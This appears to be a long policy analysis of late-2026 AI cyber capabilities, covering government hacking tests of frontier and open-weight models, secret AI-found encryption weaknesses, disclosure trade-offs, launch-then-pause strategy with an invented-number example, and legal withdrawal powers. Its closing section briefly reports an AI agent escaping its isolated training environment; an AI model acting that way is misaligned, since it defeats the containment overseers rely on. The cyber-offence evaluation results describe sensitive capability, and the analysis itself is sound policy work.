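Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the same model with much more post-training, the training that follows the initial, most expensive stage. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot published the weights in November.

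AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old one. The following details come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). On the first network, a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, the models started inside. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the models started outside with no password, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never quite finished. A successful attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model completed the third network, Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted route in.

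There were too few attempts to show which model is better or to detect a modest difference. The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro turns flaws into attacks, the task at which Kimi K3 was weakest. Moonshot's restrictions may have had most of their effect on that task. The model refused nothing on the networks, and AISI needed no jailbreak to run its tests.

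If the government had never let Fable 5 return, anyone with enough computing power could still have downloaded a model by November that was about as good at attacking a small company's network, with no classifier and no logs. The ban would have delayed that kind of attack by about five months, and perhaps delayed the building of new exploits for longer. The delay might also have been longer if Moonshot did learn from Fable's outputs, because a ban would have cut off most of them. But this estimate covers only open models. GPT-5.5 was already public in June, with its own safeguards, and the strongest closed models soon became much more capable than Mythos 5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the hardest network in every completed run.

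### Patches and attacks in the autumn

For some months, the main visible effect of these models was on software repairs. In September, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI would favour attackers because defenders could not yet use it as freely. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The position was similar on 3 November, when the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports Horne saying that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a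 month.

Horne thought the danger was that people could now use AI to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale. He did not think AI had created new ways to attack. Officials warned that the change was accelerating, though experts had not yet seen attacks increase as quickly as discoveries of flaws.

By then Fable 5 had been back for four months. The lack of a visible rise in break-ins is only weak evidence that its return did no harm, because a break-in can go unnoticed for weeks. A later rise would not by itself show that the return was a mistake, since attackers could also use open models.

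### What a delay is worth

Schneier argued that the shutdown would not help because the problem was the general rise in AI capability, not any single model. He expected other leading developers to be a few months behind and open models less than a year behind, so "any ban only serves to delay the problem for a short while." He was right about the timing, but some of his evidence is weaker. He wrote that a Prague company, apparently AISLE, had reproduced Anthropic's results with a smaller model, but AISLE had shown its models the relevant code.

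He accepted that a delay could be useful if people used it to agree on what to do, but thought the world had no way to reach such an agreement. Developers can, however, fix software flaws without an international agreement, as Mozilla did with Firefox. AISI treats the time open models take to catch up as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get similar tools. By that measure, five months is worth a lot to a company that controls its own code and much less to volunteers who already have more bug reports than they can check.

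The June order wasted most of the time it gained because it also took the model away from defenders. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued this in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Attackers who use a closed model leave a record on its developer's servers, which can expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 let them work in private on eight processors in a warehouse, and it came out just as defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Saxe overstated GLM-5.2's strength by relying on reports that it nearly equalled GPT-5.5. AISI found it closer to models from the previous winter. His point about records does not depend on that comparison, and it applies more strongly to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

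The restrictions favoured defenders only between 26 June and 1 July, when approved organisations could use Mythos 5 and the public could not use Fable 5. If the order had exempted those organisations from the start, they would have had this advantage for almost three weeks. That is still little time to repair software, but the delay would at least have helped the people it was meant to protect.

Defenders can now expect another such period. AISI thinks that during 2027 open-weight models will probably match today's strongest closed models, which can break into a network with no known weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC has responded by telling organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

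## The encryption findings of 2026: warning of a weakness without describing it

The public could use Fable 5 for three days before it went offline, but has never seen the encryption findings of 2026. In early December, US officials and two AI companies announced that AI had helped to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which systems are affected or how an attack would work. Outsiders have been told little more than that AI can help find such weaknesses, and they cannot check the claim.

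Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and shows who sent it. Much of it relies on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to get a given number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but people trust them because experts have tried for decades to solve them and failed. A much better method of solving one would weaken every product that relies on it, and the owners would have to replace the system because they could not repair it.

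### What the companies and the agencies have said

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Google also reported progress, though less. By his account, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

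The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, gave the first public warning on 2 December. It urged the owners of classified and military systems to replace their older cryptography faster, and eight large technology companies backed it the same day. The NSA and two other US agencies also said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

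A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, so his remarks don't show that British experts reached the result independently.

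It is less clear whether anyone has paused the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop, and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The security blog int08h (2026) quotes an earlier report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because he feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

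VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown and proposed rules for future research. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The NSA could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI even if it had asked two companies to stop one kind of research.

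In their joint statement, the companies neither announced a pause nor mentioned a request for one. The NSA probably made some request of this kind, since several news organisations reported it separately, but its terms and effect remain uncertain. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and added safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

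### The published papers are a different matter

Anthropic had also published its own cryptographic results, which made the December warning easy to misread. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found in July with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The other worked against a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

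On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the new systems people are adopting because a future quantum computer could break the old ones. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use. Whitehouse said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as this work and concerned other algorithms.

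Outsiders can test the published results. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right claim.

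Nobody outside a small circle can do either with the unpublished findings. Secrecy could delay the discovery that the danger is smaller than it first looked, as with the botulinum sequence. OpenAI or Anthropic could convince sceptics by solving a public test problem that was previously out of reach, but doing so would also give rivals much better evidence that the approach works.

The companies did say that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Faisal adds that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used older system that featured in the rumours.

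Even the affected systems may still be hard to attack in practice, because cryptographers call a system "broken" when any attack is clearly faster than its designers allowed for. Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 10 trillion years. A new method that takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps would count as a serious break, but the same computer would still need about 40,000 years. At 2<sup>80</sup> steps, it would need two weeks. The public does not know where in this range the findings lie, although "plausibly could", in VandeHei's report, suggests an attack that would take a huge amount of computation but is no longer absurd.

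### What a rival learns from the warning alone

Before December, the head of a foreign codebreaking agency had good reason to doubt that AI would help much. On 28 November, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Cook (2026) still gave a reason to suspect that the laboratories were not hiding encryption breakthroughs. A week later, the companies had confirmed that at least two teams had made such breakthroughs using AI models under test, and that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics rather than in faulty software. A rival now has a much stronger case for devoting a year of computing time to the problem.

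The warning also gave clues about where the weakness was. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, read the NSA's guidance on the day it came out. The guidance listed the methods operators should look for in their systems and the older ones they could keep using temporarily. Valsorda compared the two groups in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) and concluded that one widely used family of systems was probably much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack did not need a quantum computer, because the agency had not mentioned any progress in building one.

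Others urged caution. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA normally recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so leaving another off its list "doesn't inherently mean that the algorithm is insecure". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi also objected that the agency had dropped the most suspected algorithm a decade earlier, int08h reports. But an attacker can decide what to examine first without proof. By 5 December the rumours had gone from vague to specific, as Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*.

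Officials and companies narrowed the search further when they tried to calm the public. They explained that the new standards were safe, that the findings had nothing to do with the published papers, and that the affected algorithms were in current use. Each of these facts helped defenders but also removed some candidates from an attacker's list. A warning that named no systems would have told attackers less, but system owners would not have known what to replace.

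All this is still far less than an attack, because the companies withheld the method, which they needed expert staff and unreleased models to find. The warning is most useful to those in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who here are probably states with their own mathematicians, strong AI models and a lot of computing power. Whitehouse seemed to have the same group in mind when he said the threat would remain "the domain of national security".

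### A reason to replace systems early

Defenders can act on a warning without knowing how the attack works because replacement encryption already exists, an advantage governments did not have with bird flu. NIST has published post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI explained that these use different mathematical principles and don't have the same weaknesses.

Many organisations had not treated the move as urgent, since nobody knew when a powerful quantum computer would arrive. The findings gave them a reason to hurry that does not depend on quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting one older type of key, which website certificates depend on, in March 2027. The NSA accepted a combination of old and new methods that it had previously advised against. Valsorda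 attributed this to the agency's wish to move quickly with software that is already widely available.

Britain reacted more calmly, and the National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that this encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything. Organisations with old equipment, or products that cannot update themselves, have much more to do.

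The secrecy made it harder to respond well to the warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how apparently mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Some owners responded sensibly. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that, within hours, 50 bitcoins were moved to a safer kind of address from each of four wallets that had been untouched for almost 17 years.

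But Soghoian argues that carrying out major upgrades in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. That would be a form of tiered access, though a briefed expert might be able to reveal the essential idea in a sentence.

### Messages that someone has already copied

Replacing an encryption system protects only messages sent afterwards. The NSA warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Someone who copied an encrypted message in 2024 can keep it until an attack exists that can decrypt it. The sender cannot recall that copy or encrypt it again, much as Meta could not recall LLaMA's weights.

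Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the migration takes *y* years, and an attack becomes practical in *z* years, then some data will become readable too soon when *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the migration takes three years, and an attack becomes practical in ten. An adversary who copies a record sent today could read it ten years too early. If the hospital finishes migrating in six months instead, it avoids two and a half years of further exposure, but records that someone has already copied remain at risk.

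By contrast, an attacker who learns to forge a digital signature in 2030 gains little if everyone has stopped accepting that kind of signature by then. Valsorda therefore advises protecting the secrecy of connections first, though he thinks replacing signatures has become urgent too.

Withholding the method for a year can protect some of the data that adversaries have already copied, which a migration cannot do, provided they don't find the method themselves. It may increase *z*, the time until they can break the encryption, and many secrets lose their value with time. A company's plans for next spring will be harmless in two years, while a list of informants may be dangerous for decades.

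### How attackers have responded to earlier warnings

The best-known evidence that a warning can give an enemy an idea comes from an al-Qaeda computer that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul in late 2001. *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive*, his 2004 article in The Atlantic, describes its contents. One file was an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. Writing about biological and chemical weapons, he said that his side "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

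This is stronger evidence than most claims about motive because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, though he may still have exaggerated. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, so anyone who followed the news could have got the idea without American officials.

Al-Qaeda acted on it, starting the project with a few thousand dollars and looking for trained scientists. The 9/11 Commission reported that one of them, Yazid Sufaat, spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. The American-led invasion ended the work in late 2001. A US commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than the agencies had believed. But al-Qaeda seems never to have had a usable biological weapon, and it never carried out a biological attack.

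The warnings therefore appear to have given al-Qaeda a goal but not the skill to reach it. They also described the weapons as easy to make, which is probably what attracts a would-be attacker most. The officials who spoke in December 2026 stressed the difficulty instead. If attackers believed them, ordinary criminals had little reason to try, but a state might conclude that it had no competitors.

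In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, researchers at the security company Symantec, measured how long attackers used software flaws before the public knew of them. They had records of when each file appeared on 11 million computers between February 2008 and March 2012. They searched these records for files later recognised as malicious, to see whether any had appeared before the corresponding flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they became public, for 312 days on average.

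After a flaw became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Most of the earlier attacks had hit few computers, apparently because the attackers chose targets carefully and wanted to keep the flaw secret. Publication let other attackers use it too. The study had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, so some of the attacks might have spread anyway, but such a large rise is hard to explain without publication.

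*How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by Google's security company Mandiant, gives more recent figures on how quickly attackers act. It covers 138 flaws that were first exploited in 2023. Attackers used 97 of them before a repair existed. Of the other 41, they began exploiting 12 within a week of the repair and 23 within a month. These intervals have probably shortened since, because AI has made it easier to turn a known flaw into an attack, as the tests of Mythos Preview showed.

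Publishing a flaw also prompts its vendor to fix it. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A rise in attacks after disclosure therefore does not by itself justify secrecy. Attackers who were already secretly using the flaw can no longer use it against people who install the fix, though people who don't install it face many more attackers than before.

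The software studies mostly concern flaws that somebody had described, or at least repaired, in public. A closer parallel to December 2026 comes from July 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Several companies released a repair the same day. Kaminsky withheld the details and asked other experts not to speculate about them for about a month. Wired reported that the details came out after 13 days, when one researcher publicly guessed them and a company that had been told about the flaw confirmed the guess by mistake.

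Those experts could study the repair for clues, and the fault they were looking for was simple enough to explain in a few minutes. A new attack on decades-old mathematics should take much longer to reconstruct. But the experts in 2008 did not have AI models that could do research mathematics. Defenders could also install that repair in days, whereas replacing the world's older cryptography will take years.

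### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argues that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but should not slow their research. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it. If honest researchers stop trying, users learn less about which systems deserve that trust. Goldwasser supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, especially when defenders need time to act. But she thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her position is common in her field.

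Green gave a related reason for optimism in July, saying there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (the study of how to break codes), because the world was already choosing and adopting new systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). A weakness in a candidate like HAWK can be fixed with little disruption, since few people depend on that system yet. Fixing old systems would be more disruptive because billions of devices still use them.

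The first argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. The companies are responsible for their own security, and the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview showed that it can fail. During a pause, the companies would not be making new discoveries that could be stolen. Defenders would also have more time to replace old systems before a practical attack exists anywhere.

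Goldwasser assumes that rivals can make similar discoveries themselves, so a pause in America mainly deprives defenders of warning. Supporters of a pause assume that rivals are far enough behind for theft to be their quickest route. If a rival is two years from finding the weakness alone, a stolen file could save it most of that time. If it is only two months away, the file would save it little time, and warning defenders matters much more than preventing the theft.

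The public evidence favours Goldwasser on this point. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that anyone with a strong enough model can find them fairly easily. But both companies are American and among the world's most advanced developers, so their success is weaker evidence of what a laboratory further behind could do. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability doesn't resolve that uncertainty, because the lag in research mathematics may be longer or shorter.

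Like the H5N1 pause, a voluntary halt would not bind anyone who refused to join. Soghoian thinks telling laboratories to stop is unwise and won't work, and int08h expects any pause to be temporary. Earlier controls on cryptography had odd results. In the 1990s the engineer Phil Karn could export a printed book of encryption code from the United States, but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

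The arrangement that the NSA reportedly wanted is more defensible than a complete halt. A small team could keep looking for weaknesses while fewer people had access to the results, which would reduce the risk of theft without leaving defenders ignorant. Its main drawback is that the NSA would supervise the work. The agency gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret from the owners of the affected systems. Soghoian argues that the government's existing process for weighing secrecy against public safety already favors secrecy. Including NIST and a few outside cryptographers in the decisions would reduce that problem, though slightly more people would then know the method.

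## Launching first and pausing later: when the strategy works

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the encryption weaknesses but withheld the attacks, and the NSA reportedly asked them to stop looking for more. This is one form of launch-then-pause, which means releasing or showing a capability, then restricting it or halting further work if it proves dangerous. The term covers three different plans. A developer can release a product to everyone and withdraw it if harm appears, release it to a few people and widen access in stages, or announce a capability and then stop. These plans fail in different ways, so a good argument for one may not support another.

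### The case for each plan

OpenAI has long argued for putting AI in many people's hands early. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes the company's view that people would then get used to the technology and quickly expose its flaws. Two senior staff left that May, complaining that safety had taken a back seat. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reports their reply that there was "no proven playbook" and that experience could help show the way. OpenAI now also makes an argument about the distribution of power. Its *Built for broad benefit* says that the world will be more resilient if more people can help make it so.

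Releasing early lets a company find flaws while its models are still fairly weak. Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of people will try, and some problems appear only when a model is connected to other software or when users find ways to make it more capable. But attackers learn from the same release, and the argument for releasing early depends on the first mistakes being small enough to correct. That assumption is much less reasonable for a model that can break into a company's network than it was for a chatbot that insulted people.

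Staged release, as with GPT-2, limits how many people an early mistake can reach. It can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic intended with Mythos Preview. But the first users are few and usually well behaved, so a trial may reveal many product faults while providing almost no information about misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt serious misuse. A trial with 5,000 users has about a 5 per cent chance of including any such person, while a launch to 10 million people would include about 100.

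A staged release also does little to keep a capability quiet if the developer announces the first stage. Saying nothing until later is possible but hard. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, recalls that a news article revealed the Mythos models in late March, before Anthropic had said anything publicly about them.

Announcing a result and then halting warns outsiders without giving them the tool. This works best when a lot of difficult work separates the announcement from a usable weapon, few groups could do that work, and defenders can act on the warning alone. The encryption findings seem to meet these conditions fairly well. The H5N1 researchers' pause met only the first two, since health officials wanted the details. The strategy works worst when rivals already have the money, staff and equipment and lack only the confidence to use them. The announcement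 then gives them that confidence, and the pause applies only to the people who were ahead.

### What a developer can still restrict

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave the most detailed plan for correcting a model after release. They wanted developers to have options short of switching a model off, because customers might depend on it. A developer could block particular users or admit only approved ones, limit how often people use the model, remove features or filter its answers, prohibit certain uses, or shut it down. A shutdown could range from taking the model off the market to destroying its files.

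In one scenario, a company raises the limit on how many requests its customers can make each hour. Customers discover that this makes AI agents practical, and opposition forces use such agents in a campaign to destabilise the government of a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying the culprits before raising the limit again.

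The company can react that quickly only because it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into four steps, which they adapted from the way organisations respond to cyberattacks:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides which events will trigger a restriction and who can order one, and arranges substitutes for customers.
2. **Monitoring.** Staff watch how people use the model, investigate anything unusual and pass serious cases to whoever makes the decision.
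3. **Execution.** The developer applies the restriction, tells customers and the authorities, and switches critical users to the substitute.
4. **Follow-up.** It repairs the model, restores service if that is safe, and changes its plans in light of what happened.

Anthropic had some of this in place in June 2026, including logs of user activity and an older model that could take over from Fable 5. But it had no list of users with verified nationalities. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that a developer with a list of approved users can keep serving them while cutting off everyone else. Such a list arrived only two weeks into the shutdown.

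They acknowledged that the plan covers only closed models, because the restrictions are largely unenforceable once people have the weights. They also warned that monitoring can produce too many false alarms, that skilled attackers may evade it, and that automated systems can fail faster than staff can respond. In another scenario, outsiders use a second company's leaked model to get past a closed model's filters faster than its owner can repair them. The owner then has to shut the closed model down, even though it kept control of its own weights.

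A company might also choose not to use these powers, because pulling a popular model costs money, may bring lawsuits and sends customers to competitors. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues note that few customers had come to rely on either. They worried that companies would hesitate once a model had become part of many other products. The Fable 5 shutdown doesn't show whether companies would hesitate, because Anthropic was responding to a government order.

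All these restrictions limit access, but they don't affect what competitors learned from the launch. A simple calculation shows how much that can matter.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a new capability and that uncontrolled access to it causes 100 units of harm a month. If nobody demonstrated it, someone else would release an uncontrolled equivalent in eight months. The developer launches the capability now and withdraws it after three days, or 0.1 month. The launch brings the equivalent's release forward by two months, to month six. Until then, saved outputs and copied methods cause 10 units of harm a month.

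The three days online cause 10 units of harm, and what remains after the withdrawal causes 59 over the next 5.9 months. The equivalent then appears two months earlier than it otherwise would have, and causes 200 in those two months. The total over eight months is 269. It would have been 800 if the developer had left the product up, and zero if the developer had never shown the capability to anyone.

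More generally, if the product is online for *t* months, the leftovers cause *r* units of harm a month and the demonstration brings the equivalent forward by *a* months, the total harm is 100*t* + *r*(8 − *a* − *t*) + 100*a*. In the table, only *a* changes; the withdrawal is still quick and *r* is still 10. The last column gives the share of harm over the following 12 months that defenders would have to prevent, thanks to the early warning, to make up for the launch. Everyone has the capability during those months in any case, and it would normally cause 1,200 units of harm.

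| What the developer does | Harm over eight months | Later harm that defenders must prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never shows the capability | 0 | None |
| Withdraws it, no acceleration | 89 | 7 per cent |
| Withdraws it, two months' acceleration | 269 | 22 per cent |
| Withdraws it, five months' acceleration | 539 | 45 per cent |
| Leaves it online | 800 | 67 per cent |

Once the product is out, withdrawing it is clearly right, since that prevents 531 of the 800 units of harm. But most of the remaining harm comes from the acceleration, which the developer can no longer change. Each month of acceleration adds 90 units, as much as leaving the product online for another month. Taking a week to withdraw the product instead of three days would have added only about 12 units. Companies tend to point to how fast they reacted, but in this example speed hardly matters after the first few days.

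The leftovers matter more if people have copied something that works by itself. If many users have the weights, for example, the leftovers might cause 50 units a month instead of 10, which would raise the total from 269 to 505.

The answer also changes if a rival is close. With an equivalent one month away and no acceleration, launching and withdrawing causes 19 units of harm, and defenders would make up for that by preventing less than 2 per cent of the later harm. Withdrawing also achieves little in this case, because it prevents at most 81 units of harm. Anthropic was in roughly this position when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon after Mythos Preview. But any developer can claim that a rival is a month away, and will be tempted to believe it.

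A 22 per cent cut in later harm is plausible for organisations that can quickly repair their own software, but overstretched volunteers would probably struggle to achieve it. The table also favours the launch by crediting it with all the extra defence. A developer can often warn defenders privately, as the DNA screening team did before it published, so the launch should get credit only for what people do in response to it that they would not have done after a private warning. This extra response is sometimes large, because an incident in the news can attract money and attention that a confidential memo would not. The calculation also ignores any good the product did while it was online and any harm that defenders prevent during the first eight months.

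### Which inputs anyone has measured

People usually know how long a product was online, and they have decent measurements of lag for some abilities, such as AISI's estimate of four to seven months for the best open models on hacking tests. But the developers of those models had already seen what the leaders could do. In the example, an observer would therefore measure a lag of six months, rather than the eight months it would have taken followers without that knowledge. Calculating the longer lag requires adding back the time that followers saved, which nobody has measured.

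The closest available evidence on acceleration is Cottier's estimate that knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind and Google six months, with a range of one to 18 months. The estimate is based on judgement and interviews, and it concerns a general model that OpenAI never withdrew. In the example, harm is 179 units with one month of acceleration and 539 with five, so this unknown alone can determine whether the launch was defensible.

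The other inputs are mostly guesses. Researchers have counted copies of deleted image models, but not the harm the copies did. They have also counted Grok's sexualised images, which gives some indication of the rate of harm but no way to compare it with a break-in at a hospital. For defence, there are counts of repaired flaws, but no good estimate of how many attacks the repairs prevented. Anyone who proposes to launch first and pause later is therefore relying on numbers that nobody has, and should at least state what they assume about acceleration.

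### When waiting is worth the cost

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the similar problem of whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if preserved. Development is irreversible, while preserving the land leaves the option of developing it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people will learn more in the meantime, comparing only today's expected benefits makes development look better than it is, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. They called the value this comparison leaves out quasi-option value.

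Suppose a launch has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless and bringing 10 units of benefit, and a 20 per cent chance of causing 30 units of lasting harm. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 units, so launching looks worthwhile. Now suppose that three months of testing would reveal which case is true but reduce the benefit to 9 units, because users would get the product later. The developer would launch only if the product was harmless, so the expected result would be 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 units, which is 5.2 more than from launching immediately.

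The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the tests reveal. If they revealed nothing and the developer launched anyway, it could expect only 1.2 units, which is worse than not waiting. In economic terms, OpenAI's argument is that if release is the only way to learn how people will use a product, a developer that waits loses value by delaying and gains nothing in return.

How far that is true depends on what the developer needs to know. It can test whether an unreleased model can write a working attack, as government institutes already do, but it can't easily test how criminals will adapt the model to their business or whether lonely people will come to depend on it. For questions like these, a small trial is better than a full launch if it can answer them. The comparison with land is slightly misleading here, because a land developer can fence off one acre as an experiment and leave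 the rest wild, whereas an AI company that announces even a small trial irreversibly reveals the capability to everybody.

### Powers that begin at release

Most of the legal powers to withdraw AI apply after it has been released to the public. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine companies that don't comply. National authorities have similar powers over AI products that pose a risk. Under the Act, withdrawing a product means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back or disabling it. A company that has published a model's weights can withdraw them if ordered to, but has no way to recall them.

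The Act largely leaves research and testing alone until a product goes on the market, so these powers usually apply only after a capability has been demonstrated. They still give a company that might lose its European customers a reason to test more carefully beforehand, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. But if these precautions fail, the Commission can only restrict access.

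The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order the president signed on 2 June, is meant to work earlier. It set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see powerful models first. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that agencies including the NSA were to develop classified tests of cyber ability, and that a model that passed a certain threshold would become a "covered frontier model". The government would then get up to 30 days with the model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry had wanted 14.

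Thirty days is useful for finding a flaw in a model's safeguards. Because the tests are classified, a high score need not reveal anything to competitors, unlike the scores that companies publish at launch. But the executive order gives officials no power to block a release. It expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, clearance or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model on day 31 even if the government objects.

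Fable 5 came out a week after the president signed the order. Agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), so officials could not use it yet. Three days after the launch, they used export controls instead. Forrest, a lawyer who writes about AI, warned at the time that action after release won't always succeed, especially with open models.

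Export controls could in principle apply before a launch, since a government can require a licence for technology that a company has not yet shown to anyone. But they no longer apply once the technology is published. American rules generally exempt public information and software, which is why Phil Karn could export a printed book of encryption code. China's draft controls of October 2026 make a similar exception for published AI technology.

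The exemption makes sense because it protects ordinary scientific exchange, and because requiring a licence for something anybody can download would be futile. But it also lets a company end the government's control over a model by publishing it. The US government could restrict Fable 5 after launch because Anthropic had kept the weights. If Anthropic had posted them online on 9 June, the order would have been much harder to justify in law and would have achieved very little. A government that wants to use export controls on an open-weight model therefore has to decide before the release, when it knows least about the model.

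### Promises to pause

Companies can stop earlier than governments can make them, because they see their own results first. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. OpenAI said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports this from the company's own account. The pause shows that a leading laboratory will sometimes stop work without a legal order, but one company's pause after an alarming incident is weak evidence of what others would do over a longer period.

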